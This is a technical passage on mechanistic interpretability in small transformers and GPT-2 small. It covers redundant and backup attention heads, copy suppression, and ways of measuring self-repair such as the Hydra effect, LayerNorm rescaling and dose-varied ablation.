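The model in that experiment only matched labels. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) studied a somewhat more realistic model with 51 million parameters, MLPs, and 8 layers of 16 heads. Xu trained it on simple children's stories mixed with passages containing a secret code word and a later request for it, and repeated the training six times, changing only the random seed.

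To find candidate heads, Xu estimated how many independent directions each head's output varies in from one prompt to the next, rather than using ablation. A head that always attends to the same place produces nearly the same output each time and scores close to 1. In one of the six models, the scores of four first-layer heads rose from about 2 to about 22 just as the model learned to retrieve code words. These heads also attended to the code word's earlier position far more than a typical head did.

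Xu then set heads to zero at training step 4,000, when the model retrieved 84.3% of the code words.

| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | |
| Head 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 |
| Head 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 |
| Head 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 |
| Head 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 |
| Heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 0.692 |
| Four other heads (matched control) | 0.847 | −0.004 |
| All 16 heads | 0.129 | 0.714 |

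Removing each of the four heads alone lowers accuracy by amounts that sum to 0.366, while removing all four at once lowers it by 0.692. Nearly half of the joint drop therefore appears only when the heads are removed together. By the sign rule, the four heads are substitutes for one another, at least when the metric is accuracy.

General damage is unlikely to explain the joint drop. As a control, removing four other heads from the same layer left retrieval intact, even though it raised the loss on ordinary text almost as much as removing the circuit did (from 1.706 to 1.802, compared with 1.823 for the circuit). Removing the whole layer lowered retrieval only slightly more than removing the four circuit heads, but it raised the loss on ordinary text to 3.963.

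Removing heads one at a time clearly detects head 15. But a researcher who ignored drops below 0.1 would report a circuit containing only that head, and removing it produces only about a third of the joint effect.

The table doesn't support either of Xu's conclusions, that no single head of the four is sufficient and that the full effect requires removing all of them. Testing sufficiency would have required keeping one head and removing the other three, as in the keep-one test. Without results for pairs and triples, we can't rule out that removing heads 14 and 15 would do nearly all the damage.

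The exact size of the interaction is also uncertain. A figure caption in the same paper gives the accuracy at step 4,000 as about 0.96 before the joint removal and about 0.20 after it. The joint drop is large on either set of numbers, but the paper reports the drops from single removals only against the baseline of 0.843.

### The same task, different heads

Xu's measure picked out a different set of heads in each of the other five models, though some of the sets overlap. Most of these heads are in the last three layers. The important heads in one training run may therefore be a poor guide to those in the next, even when the architecture and task are identical.

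Xu tested two of the models more closely by removing from each the heads that mattered in the other. The first model's circuit lies in its first layer, and removing the heads that mattered in the second model had almost no effect on it. Even removing all 32 heads in its last two layers lowered accuracy only from 0.843 to 0.826.

The second model gave a different result. Its accuracy was 0.526, and removing the four late heads that Xu's measure had picked lowered it to 0.273. But removing the first model's four early heads lowered it slightly further, to 0.251. Xu takes this to mean that the second model uses both groups. But the same figure caption describes heads from one model as having no effect when removed from another, which can't be right for this pair.

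If Xu's reading is correct, the method found one group of heads, confirmed it by ablation and passed a matched control, but still missed another group that mattered just as much. A control from the first layer would strengthen the case, because removing first-layer heads can disturb everything after them and Xu reports a control only for the late layers in this model.

### When every head knows the answer but none can give it

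Testing heads alone as well as removing them can also mislead, although both experiments so far suggest it as a remedy. In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) found such a case.

The trained model has one attention layer, 16 heads and no MLP. Its input is a shuffled string of 0s, 1s and 2s followed by an equals sign. The model must ignore the 2s and output "4" if there are more 1s than 0s, or "5" otherwise, followed by an end-of-sequence token.

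A single head can do the counting by giving equal attention to every 0 and every 1, and very little to the 2s. Its output is then a weighted average of one vector for 0 and another for 1, so the ratio of 0s to 1s determines where the output falls on the line between the two vectors. A threshold on that line separates the two answers.

Zsámboki and colleagues first fitted a new linear classifier to each head's output to see whether it contained the answer. For about half of the heads, the classifier was more than 98% accurate. They then tested each head by switching off the other 15 and using the model's own output layer. All but one of the heads scored 50%, no better than guessing.

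The reason is that each head's contribution to the logits is biased. One head pushes strongly towards "4" whatever the input, and another towards "5", while the count only shifts the size of the push. Suppose the model has two such heads, and positive numbers favour "4":

| Right answer | Head A | Head B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "4" | +6 | −4 | +2 |
| "5" | +4 | −6 | −2 |

With both heads, the model is always right. With only head A it always answers "4", and with only head B it always answers "5", so it is right half the time in each case. The two heads carry the same information, and both are needed only because their opposite biases offset each other. Measured by accuracy, however, they form a perfect AND pair, so we might conclude that they do different parts of the job.

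The result depends on replacing heads with zero, as Zsámboki and colleagues did. If we instead replace head A with its average output of +5, the sums become +1 and −1, and the model is right every time. The same is true if we replace head B with its average. Under mean ablation, the two heads look like an OR pair.

In the real model, the output layer has to produce an answer after the equals sign and an end token after the answer. Zsámboki and colleagues argue that the biases balance these two requirements. They call the heads a pseudo-ensemble because many heads solve the same counting problem independently, but the output layer has to combine them unevenly to produce a valid sequence.

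The model had only 16 heads, so Zsámboki and colleagues could test all 65,536 possible subsets. A new classifier could usually answer almost perfectly from three or four heads, but the model's own output layer needed most of the heads for high accuracy and all 16 for perfect accuracy. A search over pairs would have found little, since only two pairs scored above 80%.

### How far small models can take us

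Small models allow experiments that are impractical in larger ones. Singh and colleagues trained each model in about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, so training it eight more times, each with one head active, took roughly an hour. Zsámboki and colleagues constructed by hand a one-head transformer that solves their task, then tried to reach that solution by training. None of 650 one-head models of the minimal size learned to separate the answers perfectly, but 17 of 100 with a wider residual stream did.

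We shouldn't infer from this that heads help one another to learn. When Zsámboki and colleagues trained 64 very small heads together, 0.2% of the heads were perfect, compared with 1.7% of heads trained alone. Singh and colleagues found that extra heads speed up learning, but they used a different model and a different measure.

How much of this carries over to large language models is less clear. The models of Singh and Zsámboki have no MLPs and learn a single task with a known answer. A head in a general language model may serve many tasks at once, which makes the keep-one test difficult to interpret. Xu's results show this problem even at 51 million parameters. Switching off a whole layer of heads more than doubled the loss on ordinary text, so if the only head left on in that layer failed to retrieve the code word, we wouldn't know whether the head lacked the ability or the rest of the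 model had stopped working.

We also don't know how common each arrangement is. The small models show that training, even without dropout, can produce heads whose contributions a removal test misses. We can't tell from them whether a particular null result in a large model has that cause. Olsson and colleagues studied models of up to 13 billion parameters and saw induction heads form in every model with more than one layer. Some altered one-layer models could also form them. But they had no ablations for their full-scale models, and they urge caution about extrapolating across so many orders of magnitude.

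## A mapped case: the backup heads of GPT-2 small

Researchers know most of the heads that an ordinary language model, GPT-2 small, uses for the name task from earlier sections (indirect object identification), and roughly what each head does. When Wang and colleagues mapped these heads in 2022, they found some that seemed to matter only once other heads were removed.

### The task

A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary". John is the subject of the second clause, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. One way to solve the task is to list the names so far (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

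Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, drawing names from a list of 100 first names and putting the two names in either order. They used mean ablation, which replaced an ablated head's output with its average over prompts that had the same wording but three different names. Because no name repeats in those prompts, the average keeps the grammar but loses the information about which name to rule out.

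The researchers found the circuit by working backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced its original output with its output on a three-name prompt and kept every other head's output unchanged. The resulting change in the logit difference is the head's direct effect, because the outputs of later heads are fixed. They then looked for the heads that feed into the ones they had found, and repeated this step towards the input.

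### The seven groups

The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads. In the table, L10H7 means head 7 of layer 10, counting both from zero.

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Detect that "John" has occurred before |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | Copy information about "John" to the next word |
| Induction | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Use that copy to detect the repetition |
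| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Copy "Mary" to the output |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | Push "Mary" down |
| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Contribute more once the name movers are gone |

At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend back to the first one and pass on its position. The induction heads provide the same information through a different mechanism, using the output of the previous-token heads. In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output to detect that "John" is a repeat, not to continue the pattern.

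Neither route can replace the other, although they look redundant. With everything outside the circuit ablated, removing the duplicate-token heads cut the logit difference from around 3 to 0.60, and removing the induction heads cut it to 0.97.

The S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") attend from the end of the prompt to the second "John" and pass the warning to the name movers. The warning contains both the position of the first "John" and the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by patching in S-inhibition outputs from altered prompts, and found that

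logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to Mary's position. T is 1 if the name signal is correct, 0 if it gives an unrelated name, and −1 if it gives "Mary". With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" by 3.16, so position matters more than the name.

The name movers then attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the prediction. They copy almost any name. When Wang and colleagues passed names through these heads' weights, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit.

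### How the backups came to light

Most of the groups contain several heads that do similar work, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed the three they had found all at once, expecting the behaviour to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then remeasured every head's direct effect with the name movers removed. Heads that had contributed slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors. Wang and colleagues excluded those already in another group and kept the eight with an effect above 2%, a threshold they chose "arbitrarily".

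Only four of the eight (L9H0, L10H1, L10H6 and L10H10) behave like name movers in the intact model. L10H2 and L11H9 attend equally to both names and copy both. L11H2 attends more to "John". L9H7 attends to the second "John", and the paper is inconsistent about whether it then raises or lowers the logit for "John". The label "backup name mover" therefore describes how a head responded to one ablation, and it covers heads that behave quite differently in the intact model.

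The backup work is also spread across several heads. Using the circuit alone, with the name movers already removed, Wang and colleagues took out six of the backup heads one after another. The logit difference fell from 2.11 to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. No single removal lowered it by more than 0.42, so a pairwise test could not have found one head that does all the backup work.

### The circuit's score on its own test

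The first search missed eight heads, so the second might have missed others. To check, Wang and colleagues ran their completeness test, which removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the whole model and measures the gap between the two scores.

They sampled K in three ways. Random sets and whole groups of heads, such as all the name movers, gave small gaps. The third method, a greedy search, added heads to K one at a time to try to make the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference.

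The circuit therefore fails the hardest version of its own test, and the reason is unclear. The sets that the search found mix heads from different groups, so they don't suggest any particular missing part. One set, for example, contains two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head.

The test is still worth running, because measuring faithfulness alone would not have revealed the backups. Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one of 13 heads that had no backups and no negative name movers. The simpler circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. Removing random sets of heads and whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. Greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits, so adding the backups fixed the omissions that researchers could interpret but left the worst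 cases about as bad.

### How much the name movers really contribute

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the backup heads again, using zero ablation and a single template. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate drops | Joint drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

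Removing either group lowers the logit difference by about 0.3, and removing both lowers it by 1.30, which is 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing each of the eleven heads alone. By the sign rule, the two groups are substitutes, but only partial ones, because about half of the logit difference remains when all eleven heads are removed.

Gong and colleagues also summed the heads' direct contributions before and after removing the name movers.

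| Source | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The heads don't add up to the whole because other parts of the model also contribute.)

The name movers directly contribute 2.52, but removing them causes a drop of only 0.28. Anyone who used that drop to measure their direct contribution would estimate it at about a ninth of its actual size.

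The backups already contribute 0.57 in the intact model, and their response grows with the number of name movers removed. As Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers, the average damage from also removing a backup rose from 0.046 to 0.059, 0.083 and 0.102. When they removed the name movers but held the eight backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond.

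But the backups explain only about half of the compensation. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined contribution goes from negative to positive. These heads include the two negative name movers.

### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) shows that in ordinary text, one of those two heads, L10H7, suppresses a token that the model is about to predict if the token has already appeared in the text. For example, given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" again because they tend to repeat words from the context. L10H7 picks up that prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

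The head's weights support this account. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten tokens the head suppresses most. For 95.7% of tokens, when the model is predicting the token, the head's strongest match is that same token. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

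In the name task, the name movers in layer 9 write a prediction of "Mary" into the residual stream. L10H7 and L11H10 respond to the prediction by attending to "Mary" and lowering its logit. Without the name movers, there is much less of a prediction to suppress. McDougall and colleagues checked this by replacing only the input that the two heads receive from the name movers with activations from three-name prompts. The heads' extra attention to "Mary" over "John" almost vanished, falling to 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10.

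When an ablation leaves a suppressor head with less to cancel, the result can look like repair even though no new head has become active. Suppose the name movers add 3 to the logit difference, a suppressor cancels half of whatever they add, and everything else adds 1.5. The intact model scores 3 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 3. Without the name movers, the suppressor has nothing to cancel, so the score is 0 − 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. The ablation removes a contribution of 3 but lowers the score by only 1.5, because the suppressor no longer subtracts 1.5.

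Suppose instead that there is no suppressor and that the only contributors are the name movers and a true backup, which adds 0 while the name movers are present and 1.5 when they are gone.

| Heads removed | With a suppressor | With a backup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Name movers | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Suppressor or backup | 4.5 | 3 |
| Both | 1.5 | 0 |

Removing only the name movers doesn't distinguish the two models, and neither does the interaction formula, which gives +1.5 in both cases. Removing the other head by itself does, because the score rises if that head is a suppressor and stays the same if it is a backup.

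GPT-2 small has both negative heads and backup heads that compensate when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues removed the name movers and measured how much each later head's direct contribution increased. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total increase. The backup heads react in the opposite way to the negative heads. They attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so removing the name movers makes them attend more to "Mary", and they copy what they attend to.

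Nobody has fully explained what suppresses the backup heads while the name movers are intact. Most of the backups hardly changed when McDougall and colleagues removed only the part of the name movers' output that raises Mary's logit, which was the obvious candidate. The negative heads are not fully explained either. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that when the name movers are already removed, removing L10H7 as well lowers the logit difference by 0.27. This head normally works against the right answer, but without the name movers it slightly helps rather than becoming inactive, perhaps because it pushes down "John" instead.

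Copy suppression may also help explain why models compensate for damage. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout had trained GPT-2 to cope with missing parts. Copy suppression can produce compensation without such training, because a suppressing head's response to damage is a side effect of its normal operation. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. Copy suppression also applies to words other than names. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study of prompts that contradict what a model has learned, suggests that heads favouring the true answer work through general copy suppression.

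### Why this circuit became the test case

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call the circuit the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model and say it is the most common benchmark for methods that locate components. They credit this to Wang and colleagues having worked by hand, assigned a role to each group of heads, and removed whole groups as well as single heads. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the circuit's task because the right answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and there are published findings to compare with.

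This evidence is narrow, however, because GPT-2 small has only 124 million parameters and all 15 templates follow the same pattern, in which two people are together and one then gives or says something to the other. When Wang and colleagues changed the pattern slightly by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred "John" 23% of the time. Repeating "John" instead did not hurt performance. Both results fit the proposed circuit, which relies on detecting the repeated name, but the S-inhibition heads also began attending to the second "Mary", which the original analysis doesn't cover.

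The circuit is also so well known that an AI system being tested on whether it can discover circuits could pass by recalling this one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the name movers and S-inhibition heads and lists what it calls the canonical head numbers, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and Berkeley.

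The list of backups is the weakest part for studying redundancy. Gong and colleagues drew up an alternative list without removing any heads, by looking for heads that attend to "Mary" and can copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Their procedure recovered the same three name movers, but it found five backups, only three of which are among the original eight. Some of the original eight also don't become more important when the name movers are removed, as the interaction measurements showed. Yet Gong and colleagues note that this is the only circuit with documented backup labels, so researchers checking a method for finding backups against known answers have to use eight heads chosen with an arbitrary cutoff.

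## Measuring self-repair: how later components offset a removal

When researchers remove the three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the logit difference falls by only about a ninth of what those heads contribute, because later components make up for most of the loss. This result comes from one circuit in one small model, so testing whether other models compensate in the same way required a measure that works for any head on any text.

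### Direct effect and self-repair

The measure compares what a head contributes to the answer with what the model loses when the head is gone. After the last layer, the logit of a token t is, leaving out constants,

logit(t) = w(t) · r / S

where r is the final residual stream, w(t) is a fixed vector that the model has learned for the token, and S is a normalisation factor proportional to the length of r. Since r is a sum, the logit is one too, with one term per component. A head's own term is its direct effect. It leaves out whatever the head does by changing the input of later components.

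Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between two changes:

self-repair = (change in the logit) − (change in the head's direct effect)

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 2.0 on the correct token's logit. A researcher replaces the head's output with the one it produces on an unrelated text, and the direct effect falls to about zero. If no other component changed its output, the logit would also fall by 2.0. If it falls by only 0.6, self-repair is −0.6 − (−2.0) = 1.4, so the rest of the model has offset 70% of the loss.

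This is a net figure, so 1.4 could also come from some later components gaining 1.9 while others lose 0.5 when the head is removed. The measure is informative only for heads that write the answer themselves. A previous-token head has almost no direct effect, because it supplies information to other heads. If removing it lowers the logit by 1, the formula gives −1, which reflects the damage downstream but doesn't show whether other components compensated for part of it.

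### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of self-repair. It used a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 prompts that asked for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. The researchers removed whole attention layers rather than single heads, replacing each layer's output with its output on other prompts. They then measured the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first.

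For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less damage than its direct effect alone would predict, even though later layers also lost the input it gave them. McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect before and after each removal. In their examples, one later attention layer contributed much more after the removal, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They admit that the name is loose, because sometimes only one head grows and the model still ends up worse off.

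The effect of several late MLPs also changed. They lower the logit of the leading token in the intact model, but they lowered it less after an attention layer that had promoted the token was removed. This is the same pattern as copy suppression in GPT-2 small, with MLPs in place of attention heads.

McGrath and colleagues then compared the total response of the later layers with the direct effect of the removed layer, across all prompts. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most regular at layer 23, where a straight line through the data explained 92% of its variance. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how large, so a response that reliably restored only a tenth of the loss could score just as high.

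At layer 23, where the compensation is most regular, almost all of it came from MLPs suppressing less, and very little came from other attention layers taking over. The image of new heads growing therefore fits worst at this layer. It fits better for removals earlier in the model, where changes in later attention layers contribute more.

DeepMind trained this model without any form of dropout, so dropout can't have caused the compensation. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components, which would favor networks that can compensate for the damage.

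### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention, and prompts about facts are a narrow sample of text. Rushing and Nanda instead removed one head at a time, on text from The Pile, the dataset used to train the open Pythia models. They tested the Pythia models and two sizes of GPT-2 on a million tokens, and larger models such as Llama-7B on fewer. As in the Chinchilla study, they used resample ablation.

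A typical head has a large direct effect on only a small fraction of tokens. An average of self-repair over all text would be mostly noise from tokens where the head has little direct effect. For each head, Rushing and Nanda therefore ranked tokens by the head's direct effect and measured self-repair on the top 2%.

They found self-repair in the later layers of every model they tested. It was usually partial, so removing a head still lowered the logit on average, but by less than the head's direct effect. When repair is partial, ablation can still help identify which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads tend to matter far more than the rest, and a head whose measured effect falls from 2.0 to 0.6 may still stand out. Heads near the cutoff for inclusion are harder to classify, particularly because the amount of repair differs from head to head.

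The amount of self-repair also varies from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Even for heads with clear repair on average, the amount varied enormously. On some tokens the compensation exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. One head, L20H14, had substantial direct effects, but their size had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head, so an ablation study would show little of what it contributes.

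Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. They identified two mechanisms that each account for part of it.

### Rescaling by LayerNorm

The first mechanism is the normalisation step before the logits, called LayerNorm (or RMSNorm, in a simpler version). It can compensate for a missing head without involving another head or an MLP, though researchers often treat it as a technicality.

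1. A head that favours the right token usually pushes the stream in a direction that other components are also pushing it. Taking away the head's output therefore makes the stream shorter.
2. The normalisation factor is proportional to the stream's length, so it falls from S to a smaller value S′.
3. The model divides everything that remains by S′ instead of S, so every remaining contribution grows by the ratio S/S′.

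For a head in the last layer with nothing else downstream, Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect)

The first term is the boost to the existing logit, and the second is the loss of the head's contribution, slightly magnified. Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, the head's direct effect is 1, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head would lower the logit to 11 without rescaling, but rescaling brings it to 11 × 1.02 = 11.22. Self-repair is therefore 0.22, even though no other component has changed its output.

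Rescaling can even make a removal look beneficial. If a head contributes only 0.5 to that logit of 12, and removing it shortens the stream by 5%, the new logit is 11.5 / 0.95, or about 12.1. Rushing and Nanda saw this when they zeroed a last-layer head in Pythia-160M. In Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a layer read the same input in parallel, so a last-layer head feeds only the final normalisation, and nothing but rescaling can offset its removal.

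They measured the factor directly for another last-layer head in the same model, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the tokens where the head contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero ablation can shrink the residual stream most because it puts nothing in the head's place.

The measured amount of repair depends on the metric. In the example above, suppose a competing token has a logit of 9 and the head does not affect it. The logit difference starts at 3 and would fall to 2 without rescaling. Rescaling multiplies both logits by 1.02, so the difference becomes 2 × 1.02 = 2.04. The repair is 0.22 on the logit of the right token but only 0.04 on the logit difference.

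Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers. They call this figure directional, and the caution is warranted because the raw percentages were sometimes so extreme that they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% before averaging. The capped average could be 30% because rescaling restores 30% of the direct effect on every token, or because it restores all of it on 30% of tokens and none on the rest. Elsewhere, they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For a head with a direct effect of 2.0 and self-repair of 1.4, 30% of the direct effect is 0.6, which would be 43% of the self-repair.

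### Neurons that stop erasing

The second mechanism is the one McGrath and colleagues had seen in whole MLP layers. An MLP has thousands of neurons, and each adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Some neurons partly cancel an earlier head's output.

As with copy suppression, removing the head leaves such a neuron with less to erase. If the head adds 2.0 to the correct token's logit and the neuron responds by subtracting 1.4, removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

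The neuron offsets the head's removal only if it responds to the head. If the head and the neuron both respond to some earlier component and not to each other, removing the head leaves the neuron's −1.4 in place, and the logit falls by the full 2.0. The direct effects in the intact model alone can't distinguish these cases.

To look for erasing neurons, Rushing and Nanda removed a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. They then took the tokens where the MLP compensated most and found the neuron that compensated most on each. That neuron usually lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. The MLP as a whole mostly raised that logit, so an analysis that treated it as one unit would miss the erasing neurons inside it.

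A few neurons can account for a lot of repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons per layer, the most responsive neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens tested. But about 40% of the neurons in the layer also changed slightly, in both directions, and many of those changes cancelled out. Picking the largest positive changes from thousands of neurons will always make repair look somewhat concentrated, so the leading neurons are only part of the explanation.

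The neurons that compensate also vary from token to token. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens. A list of the neurons that compensate on one set of prompts would therefore be a poor guide to which ones compensate on another.

### Why models might compensate

Neither mechanism needs a component whose purpose is to replace a failed head. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair was intentional, but came to suspect that much of it is a side effect of pushing the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

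They also propose a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, many layers take the current residual stream as a rough guess at the next token and reduce its error. Several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name. The first one does it and leaves a sign that the job is done. If a researcher removes that head, the sign is missing and a later head does the job instead.

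Some evidence supports this hypothesis. When Rushing and Nanda fed GPT-2's backup heads the residual stream that its name movers read, the backup heads began copying names. They also found a head in GPT-2 medium that contributes less when they add its own output to its input, as if the output marked the task as complete. However, informal observations suggest that later components don't repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads in this way. The hypothesis may therefore apply to heads that write answers but not to heads that supply information for later steps.

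### Varying the strength of the intervention

An ordinary ablation compares only two states, with the head and without it, so it can't distinguish a later component that switches on when the head fails from one that always responds in proportion to the head's signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) addressed this by varying the strength of the intervention.

In one study, researchers asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, the researchers found one or two MLP neurons, called the core, that account for much of the verdict. Replacing the core's activations with their values on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

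They then set the core to other values, described on a scale they call the dose:

activation = midpoint + dose × half the gap

Here the midpoint is halfway between the core's activations on the two statements, and the gap is its activation on the current statement minus its activation on the partner. A dose of +1 leaves the core's activation unchanged. At 0, the core no longer distinguishes true from false. At −1, it has the activation it would have on the partner, and doses below −1 push it past that value.

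Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses on this scale, but the researcher doesn't choose them. Consider zero ablation on a true statement, with three invented pairs of activations:

| Activation on the true statement | Activation on the false statement | Dose given by zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 8 | 6 | −7 |

In the first row, zeroing the neuron removes its signal. In the second, it pushes the neuron past the value for a false statement. In the third, the two activations are close together and far from zero, so zeroing overshoots that value by a wide margin. Mean and resample ablation also give different doses on different prompts. This might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found, although Ahmad and colleagues didn't test their account on ordinary text.

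### Counterweights and relays

Ahmad and colleagues next measured how much other parts of the model, which they call directions, contributed to the verdict at each dose. Directions are finer than whole heads: each is a single MLP neuron, a single output channel of a head, or a combination of these computed from the weights. They chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" or "lie". To measure a direction's contribution, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, with the core at the corresponding dose there, and recorded how much the model's preference for the right answer fell. A negative contribution means the direction was reducing that preference.

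Between doses of +1 and −1, the contributions followed an approximately straight line:

E = own + γ × dose

E is the direction's contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal, and γ (gamma) is the strength of the coupling to the core. If γ is negative, the direction contributes less when the core's signal is strong and more when it weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. If γ is positive, the direction passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

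One neuron in Mistral's last layer, whose weights promote the word "false", has an own term of −0.40 and a γ of −0.40 on true statements.

| Dose | Contribution predicted by the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| −3 | +0.79 | +1.09 |
| −5 | +1.59 | +1.49 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.44 |

In the intact model, the neuron works against the right answer. Reversing the core's signal removes this opposition, and at stronger doses the neuron begins to support the right answer. Beyond −1, the measurements first rise above the line and then level off, so Ahmad and colleagues claim the law only between +1 and −1.

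Of the 81 directions after the core that could respond to it, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. That ratio may not hold for the models as a whole, because Ahmad and colleagues selected the directions by their vocabulary. The weights also partly predicted the slopes. Directions whose input weights line up with the core's output tended to have stronger couplings, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models.

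To test the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½. The held-out R² ranged from 0.65 in Mistral to 0.91 in Llama. Since the new doses lie between the old ones, almost any smooth curve would predict them well. A curve with a quadratic term had about a sixth of the line's squared error, so the line is a good approximation but the response is slightly curved.

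### The same test on GPT-2 small

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on whole heads in GPT-2 small, using the name task. The core was the two name movers in layer 9. Each pair of prompts used the same sentence with the names swapped. Ten of the heads they studied are in later layers, so a change to the core can affect them.

Seven of the ten heads fit the law, and all seven were counterweights. L10H7, the copy-suppression head, was by far the strongest, with a γ of −0.89. L11H2, a backup, was next at −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues list five of the seven as backups, although one of those five, L11H6, isn't among the eight backups in the original circuit.

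Two other documented backups, L10H1 and L10H6, showed no measurable response. The tenth head, L11H10, which is the second of the two heads that push "Mary" down, responded along a curve. It gets much of its information about the core through L10H7, and when Ahmad and colleagues controlled L10H7 along with the core, L11H10 also followed a straight line. An intermediate component can therefore distort the apparent response of a later one, even when the later one's own coupling is linear.

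### Was the compensation there all along?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is the release of a coupling that is already active in the intact model. On this account, removing the core takes away a signal that the compensating components were already opposing. If a component switched on only when the core failed, its contribution would stay flat as the dose fell from +1, then rise past some threshold. Most of the measured responses instead sloped throughout.

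Gong and colleagues' graded removals give a rough check on this, though they delete heads completely instead of in doses. If the eight backups in GPT-2 small all switched on once a certain number of name movers had been removed, their importance should jump at that number.

| Name movers removed | Average damage from removing a backup | Increase from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.046 | |
| 1 | 0.059 | 0.013 |
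| 2 | 0.083 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.019 |

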